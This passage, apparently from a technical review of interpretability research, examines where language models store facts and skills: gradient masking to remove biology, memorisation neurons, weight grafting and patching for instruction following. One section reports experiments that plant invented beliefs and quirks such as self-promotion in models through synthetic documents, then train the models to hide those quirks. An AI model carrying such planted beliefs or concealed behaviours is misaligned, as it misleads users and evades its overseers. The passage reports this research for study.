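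1. **Unwanted text:** the whole network runs and computes gradients normally. The procedure then sets the gradients for $\theta_R$ to zero, so only $\theta_F$ changes.
2. **Text to keep:** the procedure sets $\theta_F$ to zero while the network runs, so only $\theta_R$ changes and the model learns to manage without the reserved part.
3. **Uncertain text:** the network trains normally and every weight can change.
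4. **After training:** the developers set $\theta_F$ to zero permanently.

A hypothetical network with two weights shows why the first rule matters. Let the output be $r + f$, with $r = 1$ and $f = 0$, and let an unwanted example require an output of 3. With squared error, the gradient is $2(1 - 3) = -4$ for both weights. An ordinary update with step size 0.25 raises each weight by 1, which brings the output to 3. Deleting $f$ then leaves 2, so half of what the network learned remains in $r$. With masking, only $f$ rises, and deleting it returns the output to exactly 1. The masked network learns more slowly, since one update raises its output only to 2.

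Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at activations. This also changes the learning signal for weights further back, and it still lets unwanted text update some weights outside the reserved part. Blocking gradients at the weights themselves avoids both problems.

### Removal, leakage and relearning

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately hid some of the Spanish among the uncertain text. At every non-zero rate of these labelling errors, deleting the reserved weights left the model worse at Spanish than filtering out the labelled Spanish did. It also left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

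A model that still knows Spanish can score badly at it just because it assigns Spanish words very low probabilities. The researchers allowed for this by adjusting the model's overall preference for each token before measuring the loss. The separation still could not be complete, because training on either language updated the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into the model's first activations.

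The larger experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from a real classifier. For any given level of general knowledge, the model had less biology knowledge than one trained without the biology articles. It also had a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping general knowledge than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Reaching the same level of general knowledge took 6 per cent more computation.

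Some unwanted knowledge leaks into the other weights when the classifier misses a text. Shilov and colleagues measured this in models of 8 to 64 million parameters and found less leakage in the larger ones, possibly because gradients from even unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the reserved weights once those had begun to specialise. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for deployed models.

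Deleted knowledge can also return with retraining. The researchers trained each biology model on biology again and counted the tokens it needed to reach the level of a model from which nothing had been removed:

| How the developers limited biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
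| Filtering out biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted subject, and the quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had seen little of it. This slow relearning is better evidence about storage than a low score straight after deletion, because it suggests that the remaining weights were almost no help in relearning. But the model was built to keep biology in one place, so the result doesn't show where ordinary training would put it.

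### Separate neurons for each text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (*Memorization Sinks*, 2025) got worse results from a simpler form of gradient masking. They wanted to isolate memorised stories, which resemble the rest of the training text much more closely than Spanish resembles English. Repeated stories updated only one group of MLP neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other stories updated only the rest. The model learned general language more slowly than usual, because most of its neurons could learn nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons made the model even worse, because the other neurons had come to rely on them.

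Selective gradient masking may avoid some of this damage because its second rule trains the model without the reserved weights, and its third lets ordinary text update all the weights. None of these papers compares the two procedures on the same task, so the difference in material could matter just as much.

Ghosal and colleagues instead used a form of dropout in which the input determines which neurons are switched off. The idea comes from Maini and colleagues, who gave each training image a few neurons that were active only for that image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, switching off all such neurons after training cut accuracy on the memorised wrong labels from 99 to 3 per cent, with little effect on correctly labelled images.

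Each text sequence gets an identifier that determines which memorisation neurons are active. The same neurons switch on whenever that sequence recurs and stay off for most others, while the shared neurons learn from every sequence. The shared neurons can also memorise, but Ghosal and colleagues argue that they tend to forget the details of one sequence while learning from others, whereas the memorisation neurons keep what they have learned while they are off. Memorised details should therefore build up in the memorisation neurons, and general patterns, which every sequence reinforces, in the shared ones.

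The experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. After standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the memorisation neurons closed more than half of this gap, and the model still performed as well on general text as one trained the standard way. But a substantial part of the gap may remain, which would mean the shared weights also memorise. The method requires identifiers that show which passages are repeats, although it tolerated errors in up to 10 per cent of them.

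The same paper gives a reason why memorised text is hard to remove after ordinary training. The researchers trained small models on 100 stories repeated 128 times, or on 100 stories with random tokens attached. Removing the random tokens harmed the model less than removing the natural stories. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training reuses general features to memorise text even when separate features are available. If the same happens in large models, some memorised passages may have no separate location for a removal method to find.

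### Can capabilities be localised when facts cannot?

*Capability Localization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that capabilities shared by many examples can be localised but individual facts cannot. Its best-known figure is a 96.42 per cent overlap between sets of neurons for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

Their case against localising facts rests partly on tests with reworded facts. They wrote five versions of each of 1,000 facts and used three existing methods to locate them in GPT-J. Across versions of the same fact, the results overlapped by 37.3 per cent for a method that selects neurons, 32.7 per cent for the top three layers from causal tracing, and 7.2 per cent for a method that finds chains of components. (The paper's introduction assigns some of these figures differently.) This shows that the methods' results are unstable, as causal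 tracing's were for the Eiffel Tower, but not that facts have no location, since all three methods could be missing it.

For capabilities, Huang and colleagues changed the procedure. They calculated each neuron's integrated-gradients score, averaged it over many problems and kept the neurons with extreme averages. They did this separately for two subsets, $a$ and $b$, of the same dataset and calculated

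$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|a \cap b|}{|a|} + \frac{|a \cap b|}{|b|}\right)$$

If each subset yielded 500 neurons, an overlap of 96.42 per cent would put about 482 in both lists. In Llama-2-7B the chosen neurons were only 0.14 per cent of the total, so chance can't explain the match.

But the overlap measures whether the average is repeatable. Two large samples of similar problems should produce similar averages for any stable feature of the data, including its English, digits and question layout. Neurons that supply a nearly constant signal, like those Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B, could appear in both lists without doing any mathematics. Huang and colleagues report a high overlap between the neurons for GSM8K and those for an emotion-recognition dataset, which they attribute to shared skills such as comprehension.

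The comparison between mathematics and facts is also uneven. The results for facts come from comparing one prompt with another, while those for mathematics come from comparing averages over hundreds of prompts. A fair test would average over many wordings of one fact, or compare single mathematics problems with each other.

Their interventions provide more direct evidence, though not for mathematics. Zeroing the chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B cut accuracy from 17.63 to 3.38 per cent on the emotion task and from 40.80 to 32.77 per cent on a programming task, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, however, the model scored 0.00 before any neurons were zeroed, so the test could not detect a loss. The 13-billion-parameter version started at only 0.38 per cent.

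They also fine-tuned selected neurons in the smaller model and measured accuracy on GSM8K after one pass through the data:

| Neurons trained | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The chosen 0.15 per cent | 24.52 |
| A random 0.15 per cent | 0.00 |
| All the others, with the chosen ones set to zero | 25.35 |

Training the chosen neurons was enough to produce the gain, and it worked much faster than training random ones. But the neurons were not necessary, because the model gained just as much without them. It is also uncertain what the gain means, because Huang and colleagues describe their mathematics tasks as requiring some skill at multiple choice. If the questions had four options, a model that had learned only to name one of them would score about 25 per cent by guessing.

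*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads, which Huang and colleagues had left out. It reports strong localisation of four capabilities across six models, with stronger effects in larger ones. It also identifies "universal" heads whose removal harms mathematics, programming and language tasks alike. An ablation that lowers a mathematics score may have removed either mathematics-specific or universal heads, so researchers need to test unrelated tasks before they call a component mathematical.

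## New facts added by fine-tuning

In the injection tests, Chang and colleagues knew which weights held the new sentence because they had frozen all the others. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so researchers have to work out afterwards which changes mattered. Researchers first used weight grafting to do this for skills, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and have since used it to study new facts.

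### A region that is enough

Panigrahi and colleagues looked for a set of weights that met two conditions. The set had to be tiny, and a pretrained model that received the fine-tuned values of those weights had to perform about as well as the fully fine-tuned model. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so they searched by optimisation:

1. They ranked the weights by how far fine-tuning had moved them and put the top 0.001 per cent in a starting mask.
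2. They replaced the mask's on-off switches with adjustable values between 0 and 1, which made it possible to train the mask.
3. They trained it for 100 steps to improve the grafted model's performance on the task. This added some weights to the mask and removed others.

The final masks contained fewer than 8,500 weights. With the larger training sets, the grafted models averaged 91.3 per cent accuracy on single-sentence tasks, and the fine-tuned models averaged 92.0 per cent. On tasks that compare two sentences, the grafted models averaged 80.9 per cent and the fine-tuned models 84.3 per cent.

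Biases, the constants that a network adds at each step, make up about 0.1 per cent of the model's weights. Training only the biases worked almost as well as training everything, with 87.8 against 88.0 per cent on one question-answering task. But when Panigrahi and colleagues took an ordinarily fine-tuned model and grafted only its biases, the skill did not transfer. This showed that ordinary fine-tuning had put the necessary changes elsewhere, which training only the biases could not have revealed.

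The grafted models' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than the fine-tuned models' did. The average gap between the two was 7.5 percentage points in the fine-tuned models and 2.5 in the grafted ones on the one-sentence tasks, and 13.2 and 3.6 on the others. The changes outside the mask therefore made the model's confidence less reliable, an effect that accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

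A mask found this way is one sufficient region, and there may be others. The search began with the weights that had changed the most, so it might have found a different region from a different starting point. If fine-tuning had strengthened two such regions, the search could have returned only one of them.

*Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Dynamic Weight Grafting* paper, notes that a graft of this kind tests only whether the weights are sufficient, and that a fixed mask can't reveal a mechanism that acts only at certain words in a sentence.

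### Swapping weights at chosen tokens

Activation patching can target the activation at a particular word, but it replaces everything that earlier computation contributed to that activation. Suppose a researcher copies the residual stream after layer 12 from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained one, at the last token of "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". If the patched model then outputs the right co-star, the name may have come from layer 12, from an earlier layer or from "Brad Pitt" through attention.

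Dynamic weight grafting keeps the existing stream and changes the weights that act on it. If $F_l(x_l)$ stands for everything that layer $l$ adds at a token, the two interventions are

$$\text{patch: } x_{l+1} \leftarrow x_{l+1}^{\text{fine-tuned}} \qquad \text{graft: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ in the graft is whatever the mixed network has computed by that point. The fine-tuned layer can add only what it derives from this stream and from earlier tokens. If the co-star's name appears after a graft of layer 12 alone, the changed weights in layer 12 must have made the difference.

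The researchers process the prompt one token at a time, so they can also switch between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next. Attention at later tokens reads the stored results from earlier ones, including any that the fine-tuned weights produced. Grafting the fine-tuned weights at "Brad Pitt" therefore tests whether the pretrained weights can use what the fine-tuned weights have added about him.

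A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, however, so a position does not identify a location in the weights. Grafting all the weights at one token shows where in the sentence the acquired changes take effect, which is partly a question about computation. To find which weights acquired the fact, the researchers also have to graft some components and leave out others.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters. They created three datasets, each with 1,000 film records. One paired real actors in made-up films, one paired made-up actors in made-up films, and one shuffled the casts of real films. They turned each record into five short articles and five question-and-answer texts, for just under 10,000 training texts per dataset.

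The models were tested with prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

### Enrichment and recall

The table gives the results for grafts of all the weights at different positions. The main results come from made-up films with real actors.

| Where the fine-tuned weights run | Top-five accuracy |
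|---|---|
| The first actor's name and the last token | Nearly as high as the fine-tuned model's, in all four models |
| Everywhere except those two places | Near zero, like the pretrained model's |
| The last token only | 53 per cent in Gemma, whose fine-tuned version scored 100 per cent |
| The first actor's name only | 28 per cent in GPT-2 XL |

The last two rows suggest two routes to the new fact. In the enrichment route, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while processing "Brad Pitt", and the old weights at "with" extract it as they would any other fact. In the recall route, the old weights process "Brad Pitt" without any information about the new film, and the fine-tuned weights supply the co-star at the last token.

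Each route works on its own for some examples, but using both works much better. Grafts everywhere else give near-zero results, so at least one of the two routes is necessary. The fact can therefore enter at more than one point in the sentence, and testing only the last token in Gemma would miss close to half of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

The words between the actor's name and the last token matter too, at least in older models. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, grafting everywhere except the first actor's name worked much better than grafting only the last token. Grafting everywhere except the last token also worked fairly well in GPT-2 XL, but the other three models scored near zero. Nief and colleagues suspect that the information moves to the words in between and from there to the last token, but they didn't test this.

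The last token of the first prompt is the preposition "with", so they used a second prompt, ending "A: An actor named", to check whether recall happens at the last token or at the preposition. The results were similar for this prompt, for made-up actors, and for the shuffled casts, where the new pairings had to replace any real ones the model already knew.

### Separating the facts from the task

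Fine-tuning on film records can teach a model which actors worked together and how to answer questions about this. A graft into the pretrained model includes both. To isolate the facts, Nief and colleagues grafted between models that had already learned to answer such questions.

The first comparison used the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A starred with B" tend to fail when asked about B. The researchers trained one model with each pair of actors in a single order and another with both orders. Both models learned the form of the task, but only the second learned the reversed pairings. The researchers then grafted parts of the second model into the first at the last token.

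In Gemma and Llama, most of the gain came from the feed-forward (MLP) weights and the attention output matrix in the last quarter of the layers. The output matrix converts the attention heads' outputs into the vector that the attention block adds to the residual stream. Grafting these weights worked nearly as well as grafting the MLP and the whole attention block. Without the output matrix, accuracy was 29 per cent lower in Gemma and 41 per cent lower in Llama.

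Nief and colleagues had expected one set of MLP weights, incoming or outgoing, to matter more than the other. Grafting either set together with the output matrix recovered some of the accuracy, but good results required both sets. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the outgoing weights alone as the place where an MLP stores its facts, as ROME does.

A second experiment combined three models: the pretrained one, a "task" model that had learned about other films and actors, and a "relation" model that had learned the pairings under test. At the last token in the second half of the layers, the researchers took most of the attention weights from the task model, and the output matrix and MLPs from the relation model. At the first actor's name, they took only attention weights from the task model. This combination reached 63 per cent in Gemma and 34 per cent in Llama.

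The task model had never seen the tested pairings, so the co-stars' names must have come from the relation model's weights at the last token. This is closer to evidence of storage than an ordinary graft, because the comparison separates weights that specify the answer from weights that only help the model look it up. But the graft transfers all the pairings together, so it doesn't identify the weights that hold any one of them.

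### Why attention knockouts give a different answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had given attention a larger role in retrieving facts. They traced the information through three steps, using about 1,200 facts from CounterFact for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

They first converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into a list of the 50 highest-scoring words, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50 per cent in the later layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at this token cut the share by about 88 per cent, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

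Blocking the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject, over a window of several middle or upper layers, reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt reduced that probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and the critical layers were earlier. Information about what the question asks therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

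Finally, they checked whether attention or MLP blocks produce the answer at the last token. For 68.2 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, an attention block's top-ranked word matched the model's final answer in at least one layer. The figure for MLP blocks was 31.3 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the figure for attention blocks to 30.2 per cent.

Nief and colleagues summarise this work as showing that knocking out attention harms retrieval more than knocking out feed-forward layers. That summary is fair for the final step but not for the first. They say their own results differ because grafting doesn't delete earlier computations.

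Both results can hold for other reasons too. An attention knockout stops information about the subject from reaching the last token, so it harms the model's answers even if fine-tuning never changed the weights that carry the information. In the reversal experiment, both models already had attention that worked for the task, so copying it from one to the other added little. The knockout measures what a model needs to compute an answer, while the copying measures what one model had learned that the other had not.

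The two papers also disagree less than "attention against feed-forward" suggests, because the output matrix is part of the attention block. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's value and output matrices and found that some heads link subjects directly to answers. In 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention supplied the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for a word in the subject. The graft results for Gemma and Llama also suggest that the output matrix helps to specify the answer.

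The papers also tested different facts and different models. Geva and colleagues studied facts learned in pretraining, while Nief and colleagues studied facts added afterwards. GPT-2 XL was the only model that both papers used, and the recall route was much weaker in it than in Gemma and Llama, which provided the main evidence about late MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also found that early MLPs were important for recalling facts in GPT-type models, but that attention mattered more than MLPs in Qwen models. Running knockouts and grafts on the same facts in the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

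### How strong the grafting evidence is

Top-five accuracy is a generous measure because an answer can count as correct even when the model gives it a low probability. Nief and colleagues chose it because a model may divide its probability between an actor's name and a film title, and because a name can begin with several different tokens. In one of their examples for Gemma, with fine-tuned weights at the last token only, the right name, "Uta", ranked fifth with a probability of 0.008, while "John" had 0.901. In another example from the same setup, "Elizabeth" ranked fourth with 0.040, behind "Julie" with 0.495.

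Gemma's 53 per cent therefore doesn't mean it would name the right co-star half the time. Nief and colleagues found the same overall pattern with stricter measures, but each route was weaker on its own.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a graft can fail even if its weights carry some of the information. Grafted models sometimes fall back on common words such as "the". In one Llama example with fine-tuned weights everywhere except the first actor's name, the top candidates were "Michael", "Ashley" and "Jennifer". The right answer, "Lindsay", came sixth, so the example counted as a failure.

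Each fact in the training texts appeared in the same few sentence patterns. To test less artificial material, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewritten versions of each article. Grafting the first actor's name and the last token together again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, and grafting everything else recovered none. But each route on its own was weaker than with the invented films. The separate routes were also weaker after gentler fine-tuning, which used a learning rate ten times lower and mixed in some ordinary text. The evidence that at least one of the two positions is needed is therefore stronger than the evidence that either can work alone.

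### Adding an update to a different checkpoint

All these grafts move weights between a model and its own fine-tuned versions. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learned weight change still works after later training has altered the model's other weights. The test used beliefs trained into models with invented documents.

They compared two procedures. The usual one trains on the documents after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant. The other trains on them at the base checkpoint and then adds the resulting weight changes, $\Delta$, to the assistant. The grafted model is

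$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side shows why they expected this to work. It is the base model plus two updates, one from the documents and one from post-training, although each was learned without the other. The procedure moves the whole update, without a mask, so it tests whether a change can be transferred rather than which part of it matters.

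In the main experiments, the documents described AI models with quirks such as excessive optimism or self-promotion, and mentioned invented companies and people. The table gives averages over four quirks, measured before a second stage of training taught the models to hide them. Belief is the probability, in per cent, that the model assigns to an entity being real, and the behaviour score runs from 0 to 100.

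| Measure | Model | No update | Update trained on the assistant | Update trained on the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' invented entities | Qwen3-14B | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Difference in belief between real and unrelated made-up entities | Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Expression of the quirk | Qwen3-14B | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
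| | Llama-3.3-70B | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

Both updates installed the intended beliefs, but the one trained directly on the assistant also made it more likely to accept unrelated false claims. Qwen's estimate of the probability that Harry Potter is real was 1 per cent before either update, 25 per cent after the graft and 55 per cent after training directly on the assistant. Nutter and colleagues suggest that this direct training interferes with what the assistant learned in post-training.

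Putting a special tag at the start of every document removed much of the unwanted belief under both procedures, but it also weakened the quirks. Even with the tag, the grafted model treated fewer fictional and made-up entities as real than the model from the other procedure did.

These results suggest that an acquired change need not depend closely on the exact weights around it. The update still installed the belief even though post-training had altered the rest of the network. In a separate test on OLMo-3, updates trained before post-training kept their advantage when added at each later stage. The method also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, though for only one quirk and one training run.

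The resulting behaviour may still depend on those other weights. In Llama, the grafted update produced slightly more belief in the target entities than the update trained on the assistant, but a much weaker quirk. The 32.1-point gap in the quirk shrank to 2.1 points after the second stage of training, but that stage included some examples of the quirk, so it may have taught the behaviour again rather than only bringing out what the graft had installed. The graft was also somewhat weaker on five false facts in Qwen, scoring 82 against 93.

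The two updates must also be different sets of weight changes, because they had different effects when added to the same assistant, even though both came from the same documents and installed the same beliefs. To identify which weight changes installed a belief, we therefore need to know the checkpoint where training began, as well as the training data and the belief. The graft's success may also depend on how closely the two checkpoints are related, since post-training starts from the base model and leaves much of it in place.

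## Instruction following: weights and activations compared across two models

In April 2026, Sun and colleagues published a comparison of weights and activations that was more controlled than comparing Geva and colleagues' knockouts with Nief and colleagues' grafts. They ran a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same input, copied either weights or activations from the tuned model into the base model, and scored both kinds of copying on the same scale.

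The capability they studied is following instructions about the form of an answer. They used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. In "English Capital", for example, the model must write entirely in capital letters, and in "Title" it must put a title in double angle brackets. Most of the results come from Llama-3.2-3B, with checks on models of 8 and 13 billion parameters.

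### A direction as the yardstick

The city of the Space Needle shows up in a single token, but an instruction to write in capitals applies to the whole answer, so the probability of one token is a poor measure of whether the model is following it. Sun and colleagues measured the model's internal state instead. They gave the tuned model pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, and averaged the difference in the residual stream $z$ at a fixed position:

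$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_{\text{tuned}}(x_i^{\text{with}}) - z_{\text{tuned}}(x_i^{\text{without}})\Big]$$

They calculated a direction like this at many layers, added each one to the base model's residual stream, and kept the layer where it most helped the base model follow the instruction. In the main set-up, this was layer 17 of 28 for the smallest model. On "Title" and "No Comma", the base model with the added direction did slightly better than the tuned model, so the direction does affect behaviour.

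The score $F(M, x)$ is the similarity between $v$ and the residual stream of model $M$ at the chosen layer and position. The gap between the two models on input $x$ is

$$G(x) = F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)$$

### Two interventions on one scale

Weight patching grafts the tuned weights of one component $c$ into the base model. Its effect is the share of the gap that this closes, averaged over inputs:

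$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with tuned weights in } c,\ x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{G(x)}\right]$$

Activation patching, in its cross-model form, copies in the component's output from the tuned model instead:

$$E_a(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with tuned activation of } c,\ x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{G(x)}\right]$$

As with the restoration score for ordinary patching, 0 means no change and 1 means that the swap closed the whole gap.

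The two effects can differ because a component's output may change for two reasons. Let $f_b$ and $f_t$ be what the component computes with its base and tuned weights, and let $s_b$ and $s_t$ be the input it receives in each model. Then

$$f_t(s_t) - f_b(s_b) = \underbrace{\big[f_t(s_t) - f_b(s_t)\big]}_{\text{its own weights changed}} + \underbrace{\big[f_b(s_t) - f_b(s_b)\big]}_{\text{its input changed}}$$

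Activation patching copies in the effects of both a component's changed weights and its changed input. Weight patching changes only the component's own weights and leaves it with the base model's input. *TuCo* (2025), which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, calculates the effect of the changed weights for whole layers.

In the four-component network, the change in A's output consists entirely of the first part, and the change in B's output entirely of the second. This is why patching either output restored the answer, but only A's weight was worth grafting.

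### Weight change times gradient

Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and more than 229,000 MLP neurons, so swapping the weights of every neuron in turn is slow. Sun and colleagues therefore estimated most of the effects:

$$E_w(c) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{G(x)}\sum_{p \in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{\partial \theta_p}\right]$$

Here $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change in weight $p$ from tuning, and the derivative is the score's sensitivity to that weight in the base model. If tuning changed a neuron's two weights by 0.3 and −0.1, and the sensitivities are 0.2 and −0.1, the sum is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07. Dividing by a gap of 0.5 gives an estimated effect of 0.14. If actually swapping the weights closed only 0.1 of the gap, the estimate would be too high, because the calculation holds the sensitivity constant between the old and new weights.

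The assumption fails completely for the switch in the four-component network. Grafting $u$ raises the answer from 0 to 2, but the switch stays off until $u$ passes 0.5. At $u$'s base value of 0, a small change in $u$ has no effect, so the derivative and the estimate are both zero.

Sun and colleagues checked how many of the components with the largest exact effects the estimate also ranked at the top:

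| Model | Top 20 heads found | Top 1,000 neurons found | Time for exact neuron swaps | Time for estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

The estimate is much better than chance, but in the largest model it misses about half of the most important neurons. The researchers ran exact neuron swaps only in a limited number of cases, to compare speed, so most of their neuron rankings rely on this estimate.

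### Middle-layer heads and shallow neurons

On "English Capital", the components with the largest activation effects were mostly heads in the middle layers and some nearby neurons. The components with the largest weight effects were mostly neurons in the early layers. The two groups shared few components, and the pattern was similar in the two larger models.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether groups of top-ranked components were necessary and sufficient. They ablated each group in the tuned model and restored it in the base model by copying in its tuned weights. They tested components before the layer of the direction $v$ separately from those after it.

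| Components | Ablated in the tuned model | Restored in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier heads, ranked by activation patching | Sharp loss | Little recovery |
| Earlier neurons, ranked by weight patching | Larger loss | Much more recovery |
| Later heads | Loss in some cases | Little recovery |
| Later neurons | Rapid loss | Large recovery |

They conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the instruction signal, the middle heads gather and route it, and the later neurons turn it into text. They consider the small overlap between the two rankings expected, because one method finds the sources and the other finds the heads that route the signal.

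In the last row, restoring the later neurons' tuned weights also brought back much of the behaviour, so tuning must have made useful changes there too. The capability therefore doesn't have a single source. It was acquired both before and after the layer where the researchers measured $v$, and a score taken at that layer can't measure changes in later layers.

The early neurons also seem to work as a group. Ablating a fairly small set of them made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for it. Swapping one neuron at a time may therefore miss changes that matter only in combination, and gradients poorly predict effects that appear suddenly.

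### Tracing back from the heads

If the heads receive their signal from the early neurons, working backwards from the heads should lead to those neurons. For each of the 20 heads with the largest activation effects, Sun and colleagues calculated which change to the head's input would raise the score most. They then ranked neurons by how much each neuron's weight changes would push the input in that direction, and compared the top 200 with the neurons that weight patching had found directly.

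In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap averaged over the six tasks was 0.542 for the best-matching head and 0.353 for all 20 heads. "English Capital" had the highest overlap, at 0.775 for its best head, and "No Comma" had the lowest average over 20 heads, at 0.246. The larger models gave similar averages. Two random sets of 200 early neurons would have an overlap well under 0.01, so chance can't explain these overlaps.

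But the two lists are not independent, because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by a gradient that leads to the same score. The tracing method mainly adds the requirement that the effect reach a particular head. A neuron whose weights changed a lot in a helpful direction is therefore likely to appear in both lists. Tracing back from randomly chosen heads would show how much overlap to expect without any special link between the heads and the neurons.

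### Are the neurons sources and the heads routers?

The argument that the heads are routers depends on restoring their weights having had little effect, but the swap put heads at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, but only a head's output weights and its query weights, which help determine which tokens it attends to. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in newer Llama models, so copying them would have changed other heads.

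That is a sensible reason, but it means the weight test misses any changes to a head's key or value weights. The activation test includes their effects, because a head's output depends on all its weights. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the omitted weights. Each head in Llama-2-13B has its own key and value weights, so swapping all of a head's weights in that model could show how much the omission matters.

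Some of the restoration tests restored equal shares of heads and neurons, between 1 and 5 per cent of each, but this comparison is also uneven. In Llama-3.2-3B, the neurons in a layer have four times as many swappable weights as the heads, so restoring the same percentage of neurons brings in four times as many weights from the tuned model.

Weight patching still does better when both methods select the same share of components. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons, those ranked by weight patching consistently recovered more instruction following than those ranked by activation patching. This supports the claim that weight patching is better at finding the weights that acquired the capability, but it doesn't show that heads acquired none of it.

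Sun and colleagues' analysis of attention suggests that some heads acquired part of the capability during tuning. The most important heads in the tuned model attended much more to the words of the instruction than the same heads did in the base model. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that heads route information rather than store it. But they chose these heads by weight patching, so the heads' changed weights helped move the base model towards $v$. A head that routes information can still have learned during tuning which information to route.

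Calling these neurons the "source" also doesn't specify what they contribute. When the researchers repeated the neuron ranking using only some of each neuron's weights, the incoming weights alone recovered much of the full ranking, but the outgoing weights alone did much worse. Tuning may therefore have mostly changed when these neurons become active rather than what they add to the stream. If so, they resemble the weight $u$, which turned on a number already stored elsewhere. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers used the partial weights to choose neurons and then restored the chosen neurons whole. Swapping only the incoming weights would test this directly.

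Both effects are scored against the tuned model, so they measure how closely the base model comes to resemble it. If the base model could follow the instruction through a different internal mechanism, the score would not detect it. Activation patching may also favour components just before the layer where $v$ was measured, since their outputs contain the effects of earlier changes. As a check, Sun and colleagues repeated the ranking on Llama-3.1-8B with a score based on the model's output probabilities and found nearly the same components. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to $v$, but the new score still compares the base model with the tuned one.

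The range of tasks is narrow. The six tasks were the only ones in IFEval for which the researchers could extract a strong enough direction, so the results may not hold for instructions with weaker directions. The detailed comparison of earlier and later components used "English Capital" and was repeated on "Title" in all three Llama models. Tests on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models also used "English Capital" but did not separate earlier components from later ones.

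All six tasks show a similar division between heads and neurons, though the particular components differ. When the researchers restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task, the base model usually improved most on that task and less on the other five. The neurons selected for a task are therefore only partly specific to it, and they do not store a general ability to follow instructions.

Sun and colleagues used the scores to merge three specialised versions of Llama-2-13B, for code, mathematics and instructions. For each head or neuron, they gave more weight to the version with the higher score. This produced the best average result in three of four combinations. Merging the code and instruction models this way gave an IFEval score of 54.0, compared with 40.3 for simple averaging. The scores contain useful information, but a better merged model is only indirect evidence of where a capability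 is located, for the same reason that a successful edit is.

### An existing circuit for tracking entities

Restoring early neurons can work only if the rest of the base model can already use their signal. An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined this possibility for a different capability. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and then ask what one of the boxes contains. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at this task, although the training did not involve boxes.

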